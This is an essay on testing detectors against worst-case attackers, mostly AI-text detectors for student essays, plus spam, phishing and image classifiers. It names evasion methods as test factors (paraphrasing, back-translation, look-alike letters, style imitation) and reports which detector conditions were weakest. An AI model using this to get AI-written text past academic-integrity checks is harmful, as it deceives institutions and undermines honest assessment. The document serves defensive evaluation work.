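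This is a good argument against treating every user as the target of a determined criminal. It is weaker when many people rely on the same detector. One dog's name opens at most one person's accounts, but a spammer who discovers that a filter misses text in distorted pictures can use this against every inbox behind the filter. If finding the weak condition costs *K* once, and using it raises the miss rate from *m*<sub>0</sub> to *m*<sub>1</sub> for *N* messages worth *v* each, the search pays when

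*N* (*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) *v* > *K*

Suppose a spammer earns 10 cents per delivered message and spends $5,000 to find a condition that raises the detector's miss rate from 1% to 60%. The spammer recovers the cost after sending about 85,000 messages.

Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked, and he agrees that everyone needs to defend against scalable attacks. He looks for attacks that people can neglect among those that require effort for each victim, such as emails based on research about the recipient. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) adds that such attackers need wealth to be visible and concentrated among a few people. A language model can now do much of the research and writing, so some of these attacks may have become scalable.

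The argument also applies only to attackers who want money. A student who needs to pass a course or a group with political aims doesn't have to make a profit.

### Real attackers guess

Another objection is that most attackers are less sophisticated than researchers imagine. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, while many researchers study attacks that use a model's gradients.

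Apruzzese and colleagues found no case of a gradient-based attack in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector that had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, they found evasion techniques known for decades that still worked.

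They concede that they can't prove the claim in their title. Their sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would not include an attack that the detector passed with full confidence. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the same view of network intrusion. An outsider can't normally inspect a company's intrusion detector or send it test inputs, and the most practical attacks are blind changes that require no knowledge of the model.

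Researchers may also misjudge which attacks take little time or money. They usually count queries, the inputs an attacker submits to the detector before succeeding. In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

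These findings give us reason to doubt that a typical criminal will run a search program against a detector for days. They give us much less reason to doubt that attackers will end up in the weakest condition, because they can get there by guessing and copying alone.

In the earlier two-condition test, with miss rates of 1% and 60%, 6.9% of the first attackers get through if they follow the benchmark's mix. Of those successes, 87% used the weak condition. If each new attacker copies a random successful attack from the previous wave, 52% of the second wave get through, and 59.9% of the third. The attackers don't need to know how the detector works, but they do need to hear which attacks succeeded, so the process will be slower where criminals keep their methods to themselves.

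### What attackers did when a defence improved

Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell after the detectors were introduced, while kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, terrorists occupied fewer buildings but carried out more assassinations.

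The new attacks could be worse than the old ones. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Hijackers also got past the metal detectors with items such as plastic guns and bottles of liquid they claimed was flammable.

CrimeSolutions, a website of the US Department of Justice, summarises a meta-analysis of five studies of airport security in the early 1970s. Tighter security led to about six fewer hijackings per unit of time and about seven more attacks of other kinds. The effect on the total number of attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so the five results aren't independent.

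The metal detectors worked well for anyone whose job was to prevent hijackings, but their benefit to a government concerned with terrorism as a whole is unclear. A detector's owner also has to decide whose losses count, because an attack that moves to another channel disappears from the detector's own statistics.

Bank card fraud is a closer parallel, because criminals kept the same basic method and changed only where they used it. When British banks introduced cards with a chip and a PIN, they correctly expected less fraud in shops and with lost or stolen cards. *The Iterated Weakest Link* describes how criminals went on cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that didn't check the chip. The banks didn't foresee how quickly this would happen.

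These cases show that enough attackers can move to change the national or international figures. But the cases are old, and they don't show what share of attackers moved, which a buyer would need to know to choose between two detectors.

### A population of both kinds

Suppose a share *s* of attacks comes from people who adapt and always use the worst cell, while the rest follow the benchmark's mix. With average miss rate *a* and worst-cell miss rate *w*,

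miss rate in use = (1 − *s*) *a* + *s* *w*

In Epoch AI's test of style imitation, Pangram had the lower average, but GPTZero had the lower worst-cell miss rate:

| Share of attacks that adapt | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| 10% | 13.9% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 29.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% |
| 100% | 48.5% | 36.4% | 39.4% |

To find where the preferred detector changes, let detector 1 have the better average and detector 2 the better worst cell. Setting their miss rates equal gives

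*s* = (*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>) / [(*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>) + (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>)]

For Pangram and GPTZero, the break-even share is 0.67 / (0.67 + 12.12), or about 5.3%. If more than one attack in 19 comes from someone who adapts, GPTZero misses fewer attacks than Pangram. The break-even share depends only on the gaps between the two detectors' miss rates. It would be the same if the other attackers used basic prompts instead of imitations, because GPTZero also missed two more of those passages than Pangram did.

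The calculation assumes that people who adapt can use any cell, which means a novelist would switch to scientific writing to avoid detection. If they must keep to their genre and can choose only the model, the break-even share rises from 5.3% to 14.3%.

It also treats the measured rates as exact, although they depend on a handful of passages. If Pangram had missed two more imitations outside its worst cell, the averages would have been equal and GPTZero would have been the better choice for any *s* above zero. If GPTZero had missed four more in its worst cell, Pangram would have been better for any *s* below 100%. The break-even share also depends on how Epoch AI treated "Mixed" verdicts. Counting them as detections widens the gap between the averages from 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points, but the effect on single cells is unpublished, so the resulting change in the break-even share is unknown.

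The share *s* is measured in attacks, not attackers. If 1% of attackers adapt but each sends 50 times as many messages as the others, they account for about a third of all attacks. The share can also grow over time as attackers copy each other.

Still, a buyer doesn't need to know *s* precisely. If the break-even share is 5%, the buyer only has to judge whether more than 5% of attacks will come from someone who adapts. When one detector has both a lower average miss rate and a lower worst-cell miss rate, as GPTZero does compared with Originality.ai, the choice doesn't depend on *s*.

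### When one success is enough

Counting misses makes sense if every miss does about the same harm. Ten thousand spam messages in an inbox are roughly ten thousand times as annoying as one, so the total harm is roughly proportional to the filter's miss rate in actual use. If few spammers adapt to the filter, that rate will be close to its average score in testing.

The even detector misses 5% of attacks in all twenty conditions, while the uneven one misses 3.45% on average but 50% in its worst condition. If 100 of 10,000 spam messages come from people who adapt to exploit that worst condition, the uneven detector misses about 392 messages and the even one misses 500, so the uneven detector is the better spam filter.

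If the 100 adapted messages carry ransomware, and each one that gets through does 1,000 times as much damage as an ordinary spam message, the expected damage is about 50,300 units with the uneven detector and 5,500 with the even one. Only 1% of the messages are adapted, but they account for 91% of the potential damage, so *s* is 91% when comparing expected losses.

For some targets a single success does nearly all the harm, as when one infected computer lets a criminal shut down a hospital. The relevant measure is then the chance of at least one success. An attacker with five independent tries in the worst condition has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once against the uneven detector and a 23% chance against the even one. With 100 tries, the chance against the even detector rises to 99.4%. A low miss rate in the worst condition is therefore necessary for such targets, but it gives little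 protection unless something also limits the number of tries.

In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017) studied this situation as a laboratory game. Participants divided resources among several targets, and the attacker won the whole prize by taking any one of them. In one version of the game, attackers put everything into one target, although theory predicted that they would spread their resources over all of them. Attackers spent more and won more often when the prize was worth more to them. Both sides chose at the same time, so attackers could not look for the weakest target first, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have found it.

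Whether a defender can wait to respond to attacks also depends on how much harm the first successful one does. Herley recommends prioritizing attacks that have clearly succeeded, since nobody can defend against everything. Biggio and colleagues call this pattern of attack and response a reactive arms race, and prefer that designers simulate likely attacks before releasing a classifier. A spam filter's developer can often wait, because the first thousand messages of a new kind do little damage and provide training data, but a hospital can't learn about ransomware this way because the first successful attack could do serious harm.

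### What it costs to protect the weakest cell

A developer who trains for the worst case may lose performance on ordinary inputs. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, measured this for image classifiers trained in three ways. The figures below are losses, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, so lower is better. The average is over random small changes to each picture, and the worst case is the most damaging change that a search could find:

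| Training | Small photographs, average | Small photographs, worst case | Handwritten digits, average | Handwritten digits, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 18.1 | 0.043 | 11.6 |
| With random changes | 0.41 | 14.2 | 0.032 | 7.4 |
| With worst-case changes | 0.73 | 1.4 | 0.039 | 0.27 |

Worst-case training greatly reduced the worst loss on both photographs and handwritten digits. It raised the average loss on photographs by more than half. On digits, the average loss was slightly lower than with ordinary training, though higher than with random changes. The effect on average loss therefore depends on the task, and a developer has to measure it.

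Protecting against a detector's worst condition can also increase false positives. An editor who uses Pangram might add Originality.ai and treat a text as AI-written if either detector flags it. Based on Epoch AI's test, the effect would differ greatly between two kinds of publication.

For a fiction magazine, adding the second detector would do more harm than good. Pangram missed one of 99 imitations in fiction, so the second detector could catch at most one more, but the second detector wrongly flagged 16 of 165 human passages.

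A scientific journal would benefit much more from adding Originality.ai. Pangram missed 25 of 99 scientific imitations. In one group of these imitations, Pangram missed 16 and Originality.ai missed nine, so Originality.ai would catch at least seven of the 25 and might catch them all. It wrongly flagged one of 165 human scientific passages. An editor can therefore avoid many false flags by adding the second detector only in the conditions where the first is weak, provided that the attacker can't disguise which condition applies.

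### Measures between the average and the worst

Some researchers would rather not choose between the two extremes. Rice and colleagues argue that the worst case can give too much importance to events with almost no chance of occurring, while the average can hide small regions where a model does very badly. Their measure has an adjustable exponent *q*. Applied to a grid of cells instead of changes to a picture, it is

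*M*<sub>q</sub> = (Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> *m*<sub>c</sub><sup>q</sup>)<sup>1/q</sup>

where *w*<sub>c</sub> is again the weight of a cell and *m*<sub>c</sub> its miss rate. With *q* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *q* grows, the largest miss rates count for more, and in the limit only the worst cell matters.

| *q* | Two-condition test | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
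| 2 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 47.7% | 38.9% | 29.2% |
| No limit | 60.0% | 48.5% | 36.4% |

GPTZero overtakes Pangram at a *q* of about 1.2, so even a slight emphasis on weak cells changes the choice. The right *q* is hard to pick, because a security manager can guess what share of attackers adapt, but not whether those attackers correspond to an exponent of 2 or 10. The measure is more useful for checking whether a ranking stays the same when the emphasis changes than for forecasting how many attacks will get through.

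The measure is also hard to estimate at high values of *q* when there are too many possible changes to test them all. For the ordinarily trained photograph classifier at *q* = 1,000, Rice and colleagues estimated 1.2 from random sampling, which rarely included the changes that dominate the result. A method that steered towards damaging changes gave 5.0 with the same number of steps.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) aims for good performance under most changes to an input instead of all of them. The researchers consider worst-case training too conservative, and their method needs much less computation than worst-case training does. Their goal is sensible if the changes happen by chance, but it can be risky against an attacker, who may use the few conditions the developer gave up. If a buyer disregarded each detector's worst cell in Epoch AI's test,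 the highest remaining miss rate would be 15% for Pangram and 21% for GPTZero. Pangram would look safer only because the buyer had left out the cell in which it missed almost half the passages.

### Detectors in layers

Real systems rarely rely on one detector, so a second detector may catch an attack that the first misses. The second helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the first.

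Suppose the detectors have miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> in some cell, and the defender blocks anything that either one flags. The share that both miss can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. It also can't be less than *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> − 1, because together the detectors catch at most (1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>) of the attacks. So

max(0, *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub> − 1) ≤ share that both miss ≤ min(*m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub>)

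The share of passages that two detectors both miss equals the product of their individual miss rates only if their misses are independent. Pangram and GPTZero both did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations. They would both miss 17.6% of those passages if their misses were independent, and 36.4% if every passage that GPTZero missed also got past Pangram. It is also possible that no passage got past both. Epoch AI did not publish how many did, so the benefit of combining the two detectors is unknown.

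It would be a mistake to multiply the averages. That gives 10.1% × 10.8%, or 1.1%. But both detectors are weakest on the same kind of text, so they tend to fail together even if their errors within each cell are independent:

| Share that both miss | All 297 imitations | Gemini's scientific text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in each cell | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| As much overlap as possible in each cell | 8.1% | 36.4% |

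An attacker who can choose the cell would face the figures in the last column, which are at least 16 times the product of the averages. A defender adding a detector should therefore prefer one that is strong where the first is weak, even if its average is unimpressive.

Pangram and GPTZero flagged no human passages in this test, so accusing a student when either detector flagged an essay would have caused no false accusations. In general, the false-positive rate under this rule lies between the larger of the two detectors' rates and their sum. A university could instead accuse a student only when both detectors flag an essay. That would reduce false accusations, but attacks would get through if either detector missed them. On Gemini's scientific text, the miss rate would be between 48% and 85%.

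Layers can also do different jobs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which the first layers are designed to stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Later layers examine the far fewer events that remain. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and the system delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused a message to be detected.

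Limiting an attacker's tries can help more than adding another detector. With a joint miss rate of 17.6%, an attacker with ten independent tries has an 86% chance of getting through at least once. Allowing only one try lowers that chance to 17.6%. With ten tries still allowed, a third detector that independently caught half of the attacks the others missed would lower it only to 60%.

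## Choosing the conditions for a worst-case test

A test can only reveal a weak condition that the tester included or gave attackers a chance to find. A tester can choose the conditions in this order:

1. Write down the threat model.
2. List the factors that can vary, and separate those the attacker controls from those the task fixes.
3. Choose the levels of each factor, meaning the values to test.
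4. Strike out combinations in which the attack no longer serves its purpose.
5. Collect legitimate inputs from every group of people the detector will judge.
6. Use some of these inputs to fix the threshold before running any attacks.
7. Test a selection of the remaining cells, then more cells close to the weakest ones.
8. Let adaptive attackers look for conditions that the grid lacks.

A university that screens essays for AI-written text will serve as the example.

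### Who attacks an essay screen

For a student, the university might write this threat model:

- The student wants one AI-written essay to get past the screen and earn at least a pass.
- The student knows which detector the university uses and can buy access to it, but doesn't know the university's threshold.
- The student can use any public chatbot or rewriting tool and edit the text by hand, has one evening and $20 to spend, and can hand in only one essay.

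Biggio and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the finished decision rule and any feedback the detector gives. The tester should consider each part separately. In this example, the student can buy a copy of the detector and get plenty of feedback from it while knowing nothing about the other four parts.

A company that sells essays is a different attacker. It wants as many essays as possible to evade detection, can pay staff to experiment, and learns from the results of all its customers. The university would therefore write a separate threat model that assumes the company has a larger budget.

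### Factors and levels

For the student, the university might settle on five factors with six levels each:

| Factor | Who decides | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The course | Chemistry, biology, economics, law, history, literature |
| Chatbot | The student | Three popular ones, the newest release, an open model, an older model |
| Prompt | The student | The bare assignment, assignment with lecture notes, request for a human style, imitation of the student's earlier essays, outline first, a published prompt for evading detectors |
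| Rewriting | The student | None, paraphrasing tool, tool that promises human-sounding text, second chatbot, translation into another language and back, shortening and re-expanding |
| Final edits | The student | None, a few spelling mistakes, synonyms, look-alike letters, reordered paragraphs, an introduction by the student |

The course also fixes the language and length, and the university holds both constant. Students can't choose the subject either, but it stays in the grid because the detector may be weaker in law than in chemistry. For each subject, the university then looks for the worst cell among the 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 combinations that students control.

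The levels of a factor should include doing nothing, the most popular choices, and some choices as different as possible from the detector's training data. A set of similar choices, such as six similar chatbots, wouldn't test much.

Whether some levels count as legitimate depends on the university's rules. If students may use a chatbot as long as they write the introduction themselves, essays written that way are legitimate inputs. The university has to decide this before the test, because otherwise it can't tell whether a flag is a detection or a false alarm.

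### Attacks that no longer work

Translating a chemistry essay into another language and back may get it past the detector but turn the explanations into nonsense. To check for this, the university can ask markers to grade a sample of essays from each cell without telling them how the essays were written. It can exclude a cell if nearly all of its essays would get a failing grade.

A worst-case test should keep a condition if a fair number of essays remain usable under it. Suppose translation ruins 60% of essays and the detector misses half of the rest. Only 20% of attempts produce a usable essay that gets past the detector, but a student can read the result, throw away the nonsense and try again, so the relevant miss rate is 50%. The tester should discard only the ruined essays and calculate the miss rate from the others.

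Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) made similar decisions in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* when they built a benchmark of texts altered to mislead a classifier while keeping their meaning. The benchmark covers nine attacks, three collections of text and two underlying language models. They left out some other attacks that were too weak to fool the classifiers or whose programs crashed. One of the nine also failed on a collection of film reviews.

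A tester should record these reasons separately. If an attack can't achieve its purpose in a cell, the tester can exclude that cell. If the tester's program crashed, the cell is still untested, and an attacker with a better program could use it.

### Legitimate essays and the threshold

The university also needs essays that it knows students wrote themselves. These essays should come from every group whose writing the detector might treat as unusual, such as students writing in a second language, students with dyslexia who use correction software, and students whose lab reports follow a rigid template. Since honest students also use translation and grammar tools, some of the human essays should go through the same tools as the AI-written ones.

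An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups, as these invented figures show:

| | Human essays | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 1,800 | 9 | 0.5% |
| Second-language writers | 200 | 11 | 5.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |

If the university wants to accuse at most 1% of honest students in either group, it has to raise the threshold until the detector flags no more than two of the 200 second-language essays. The detector will then probably miss more AI-written essays in every cell, and those are the miss rates that apply when the university uses it.

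The university should set the threshold on some of the human essays and measure the false-positive rate on the rest, because the threshold will fit the essays used to choose it slightly too well. It should also do this before running any attacks, so that the attack results can't influence the threshold.

### A few dozen cells instead of thousands

Five factors with six levels each make 6<sup>5</sup> = 7,776 cells. Even ten essays per cell would come to 77,760 essays, far too many for markers to check.

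Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and often solve it with covering arrays. NIST (2019) defines a covering array as a table of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. With three factors of two levels each and *t* = 2, four tests are enough:

| Test | Chatbot | Prompt | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Basic | No |
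| 2 | A | Imitation | Yes |
| 3 | B | Basic | Yes |
| 4 | B | Imitation | No |

The four tests cover every pair of levels, such as chatbot B with paraphrasing in test 3, but they would all miss a failure that occurs only on paraphrased imitations by chatbot B.

The university needs more tests, at least 36, because any two of its factors have 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of levels and each test includes only one of them. With exactly 36, every pair would appear exactly once, making the table an orthogonal array. NIST points out that orthogonal arrays don't exist for every set of factors, and none exists for five factors of six levels.

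A simple construction needs 49 tests. Pretend that each factor has seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. For every *i* and *j* from 0 to 6, set the five factors to

*i*, *j*, *i* + *j*, *i* + 2*j*, *i* + 3*j*

and replace each number by its remainder after division by 7. Any two of the five numbers determine *i* and *j*, so every pair of levels appears exactly once. Finally, replace the imaginary seventh level with any real one, which removes no pair of real levels. If a test falls on a cell that the university has struck out, it has to add other tests that cover the same pairs.

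The same idea works for larger combinations:

| Every combination of | Fewest tests possible | This construction | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factors | More than 36 | 49 | 0.6% |
| 3 factors | At least 216 | 343 | 4.4% |
| 4 factors | At least 1,296 | 2,401 | 31% |
| 5 factors | 7,776 | 7,776 | 100% |

Testers can generate the tables with free NIST software instead of building them by hand. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) explains how to use it.

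The number of factors a tester should combine depends on how many it takes to cause a failure. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that one setting alone caused about 40% of the failures in a web server, two together caused another 30%, and almost 90% needed no more than three. These percentages don't apply to detectors, because a program either passes or fails a test, while a detector has a miss rate under each combination of conditions, and small effects of several factors can add up.

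In Epoch AI's test of style imitation, Pangram's highest miss rate required three conditions together: Gemini, scientific writing and an imitated style. The test had 18 combinations of conditions, counting those with basic prompts. A nine-test design that covers every pair of conditions would include scientific text by Gemini only once. If that one test used the basic prompt, the highest miss rate recorded for Pangram would be at most 15% instead of 48%.

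### Searching near the weak cells

A tester can use early results to decide where to test next. For the essay screen, a simple search could work like this:

1. Test ten essays in each of the 49 cells of the covering array.
2. In each of the six subjects, find the cell with the highest miss rate so far.
3. Change one of that cell's four student-controlled factors at a time. Each factor has five other levels, so every cell has 20 neighbours.
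4. Test ten essays in each neighbour not yet tested, and in 30 untested cells drawn at random.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.
6. Test the weakest cells again with fresh essays, because some will have looked weak by chance.

Each round covers at most 6 × 20 + 30 = 150 new cells. After three rounds, the university has tested up to 499 cells with 4,990 essays, about 6% of the number the full grid would need. This count excludes the essays for step 6.

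The search works well when a weakness builds up gradually. Suppose the detector misses 5% of ordinary AI-written essays, 15% if they come from the newest chatbot, 30% if that chatbot also imitates the student's writing, and 60% if a tool then paraphrases the result. Each change raises the miss rate, so the search can reach the worst combination one change at a time.

The search does less well if the miss rate stays at 5% until three particular levels coincide and then jumps to 60%. The miss rate doesn't rise in neighbouring cells, so the search depends on luck. Any three levels occur together in 36 of the 7,776 cells, so 499 cells drawn at random would include at least one of them about 91% of the time, and the design with 343 tests would always include one. If the jump required particular levels of all five factors, 499 random cells would include the one weak cell only 6% of the time.

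The search is designed to test mostly essays from weak cells, so its overall miss rate will overestimate the average miss rate. A university that also wants the average has to estimate it from a separate sample.

### Three ways to combine attacks

Once the tests are done, the tester has to turn the results of several attacks into one figure. Suppose a university takes four AI-written essays and tries two methods of disguise on each:

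| | Paraphrasing | Imitation | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Essay 2 | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Essay 3 | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Essay 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Miss rate | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The miss rate averages 37.5% over the two attacks. Paraphrasing, the worst single attack, gets 50% of the essays through. If the student can pick the better method for each essay, the miss rate is 75%.

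Let *x*<sub>i,a</sub> be 1 if the detector misses essay *i* under attack *a* and 0 if it catches it. Then

average over *a* and *i* of *x*<sub>i,a</sub> ≤ max over *a* of (average over *i* of *x*<sub>i,a</sub>) ≤ average over *i* of (max over *a* of *x*<sub>i,a</sub>)

Each of the three figures applies to a different kind of attacker. The average applies to a student who picks a method at random. The miss rate for the worst single attack applies to a student who has read online that paraphrasing usually works best but can't test the result. The per-essay figure applies to a student with a private copy of the detector, who can try both methods on their essay.

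The share of essays that evade a detector under at least one attack tends to rise with the number of attacks in the test. If a detector misses 5% of essays under each of ten attacks, and the misses are independent, that share is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%. Two detectors are therefore comparable on this measure only if the tester used the same attacks on both.

### AutoAttack and MEAD

Researchers who test image classifiers often use the per-item figure. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two use the classifier's gradients and adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label, and one makes random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

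One of the defences they tested shows how much the method of combination can matter:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.3% |
| The four attacks separately | 40.0%, 32.3%, 79.3% and 20.4% |
| Average of the four | 43.0% |
| Worst single attack | 20.4% |
| Worst attack for each picture | 18.5% |
| Figure reported by the defence's designers | 52.4% |

The attack that looks for the smallest change had no effect on this defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have thought the defence immune. For most of the other models, choosing the worst attack for each picture lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the strongest single attack did. The differences between attacks were often much larger. One defence kept 89% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another. Including different kinds of attack therefore mattered more here than choosing the worst one for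 each picture.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench lists more than 120 defence models with both their accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy. Readers can compare the two to see whether someone has since found a stronger attack on a particular model.

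Granese, Picot and colleagues apply the same principle to detectors of altered pictures in *MEAD* (2022). They attack each picture in several ways and discard the attempts that fail to fool the image classifier, because those don't serve the attacker's purpose. The detector gets credit for a picture only if it catches all the remaining attempts.

Five published detectors were tested on two collections of small pictures. One, LID, looked moderately useful against each of four versions of an attack on colour photographs, with AUCs between 69% and 89%. When it had to catch every successful version, its AUC was 51%, hardly better than guessing. To catch 95% of the attacked pictures, it would have had to flag 95% of the ordinary ones.

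MEAD is a static test because its attackers don't know about the detector. But its scoring counts an attack as successful if any version gets through, which fits an attacker who can try several times. The result understates the detector's security against an attacker who doesn't know about it and has only one attempt.

Discarding failed attempts can also make a detector score higher when it has to catch every version of an attack than when it faces only the hardest one. This happened with another detector, FS, which had an AUC of 73.5% against the hardest version and 75.4% when it had to catch all four. The single-version score leaves out pictures on which that version failed, while the combined score includes them if another version succeeded and the detector caught it.

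The essay screen could have the same problem. Suppose paraphrasing produces only one usable essay out of four, which the detector misses, while imitation produces four, all of which it catches. The miss rate is then 100% for paraphrasing alone but 25% when the tester counts the worst attack on each essay. The three figures are certain to rise in order only if the tester calculates them all over the same set of essays. Using all four essays would give 25% for paraphrasing, 0% for imitation and 25% for the combination.

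### Adding an adaptive stage

In an adaptive stage, people or programs look for ways to get past the finished detector that aren't already in the grid. The university should decide in advance how much time, money and access they get. For example, it could give two testers 40 hours each and up to 5,000 submissions, and show them the detector's verdicts but not its scores. If it records the best success rate after 100, 1,000 and 5,000 submissions, readers can judge what a less patient attacker would achieve.

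The attackers should not be the people who built the detector, since developers tend to test for problems they have already considered. Croce and Hein's results support this. In all but one of 49 cases, accuracy under their set of four attacks, AutoAttack, was lower than the designers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein had an incentive to show that AutoAttack works, but anyone can check whether an altered picture fools a classifier.

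The university should also keep some conditions out of the detector's training, such as one chatbot, one rewriting tool and one style of prompt, so that the test includes methods new to the detector. In MEAD, the three detectors that learn from examples of attacks were trained on only one kind of attack, and they performed much worse than in the papers that introduced them.

If the attackers fail, the detector may be strong or the attackers may be weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to tell these apart for image classifiers, by planting a weakness and checking whether the attack finds it:

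1. Take a picture and make many slightly altered copies, all within the limit on how much an attacker may change it.
2. Make one more copy right at that limit.
3. Keep the classifier's internal layers, but train a new final layer that puts this last copy in one class and the original and all the other copies in another.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier. At least one successful alteration certainly exists, so a good attack should find one.
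5. Repeat this for many pictures and calculate how often the attack succeeds.

They require a success rate of at least 95%. They also try purely random changes, because finding a weakness that random changes easily expose does not test skill.

The original attacks failed this check for eleven of thirteen published defences. One attack found the planted weakness for only 4% of pictures. Its code had a mistake that changed the classifier's behaviour during the attack. When Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and ran the attack for more steps, it found every planted weakness, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

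Systems with a separate detector need two checks. In the first, the planted alteration has to fool the classifier without triggering the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this check if the detector rarely reacts to the altered pictures, so in the second check the attack has to find an alteration that does trigger it. For one defence, the original attack scored 26% and 63% in the two checks. An attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

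Passing the check doesn't prove that an attack is good enough. Two flawed evaluations passed, one because the planted weakness was too easy to find, and the other because the designers had used a sound attack with the wrong labels. An attack that fails the check gives little evidence of a defence's strength, though the defence may still be strong.

A university could adapt the idea for its human testers. It could secretly modify a copy of its essay screen to let through any text whose sentences average fewer than twelve words, and give the testers the same budget as for the real screen. If they don't discover the gap, their failure to beat the real screen is weak evidence that it is secure. The university should first check that few ordinary AI-written essays have such short sentences, because otherwise the testers could get essays through without any skill.

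### Approximating the worst attacker

Even a capable team tries only a few methods. To come closer to the worst attacker, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split well-known attacks on classifiers into interchangeable parts, such as the quantity the attack tries to increase, how it measures the size of a change, and how it chooses the next step. Six parts with two to four options each gave 576 combinations, of which only eight were known attacks.

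They tested all 576 on seven collections of data, including phishing pages, network intrusions, malware and pictures. To allow for attackers with limited computing power, they defined the budget an attack uses as

size of the change + θ × computing time

where θ says how much the attacker cares about time. With θ = 0, only the size of the change counts, as in most studies.

For each budget, they then took the attack that reduced accuracy the most. They call the result the Pareto Ensemble Attack and compare single attacks against it. It represents a theoretical attacker who always knows which attack works best for the available budget. No single attack matched it at every budget.

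The best methods also depended on the target. On handwritten digits, the ten attacks that worked best against an ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against one trained to resist attacks. A developer who retrains a detector and retests it with the previously best attacks could therefore greatly overestimate its security. Repeating the whole search takes more work, but programs can do part of it. Sheatsley and colleagues describe one called Adaptive AutoAttack, which looks for a suitable combination of attack components for each new defence.

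The Pareto Ensemble Attack could understate or overstate the worst case. It covers only the 576 attacks in the study, and an attack built from other parts could do better. It also uses one attack per budget for all inputs, so choosing the best attack for each input could lower accuracy further. On the other hand, every attacker in the study could see inside the model, which few real attackers can. Sheatsley and colleagues also didn't require that an altered network connection or malware file still work, so some of their successful attacks might be useless to a real intruder.

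## Estimating the worst condition from limited samples

The miss rate in the worst cell is harder to measure than the average because the cell contains only a fraction of the test passages. With a true miss rate *m* and *n* independent passages, the observed miss rate has a standard error of √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*). A cell with a ninth of the passages therefore has three times the standard error of the full test at the same miss rate.

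A Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate. About 95% of such intervals contain the truth. For the style imitations in Epoch AI's test, they are:

| | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, all imitations | 30 of 297 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| Pangram, Gemini's scientific text | 16 of 33 | 48% | 32% to 65% |
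| GPTZero, Gemini's scientific text | 12 of 33 | 36% | 22% to 53% |

A tester needs about 385 passages from a single condition to measure a miss rate near 50% to within five percentage points. The whole test contains fewer imitations than that.

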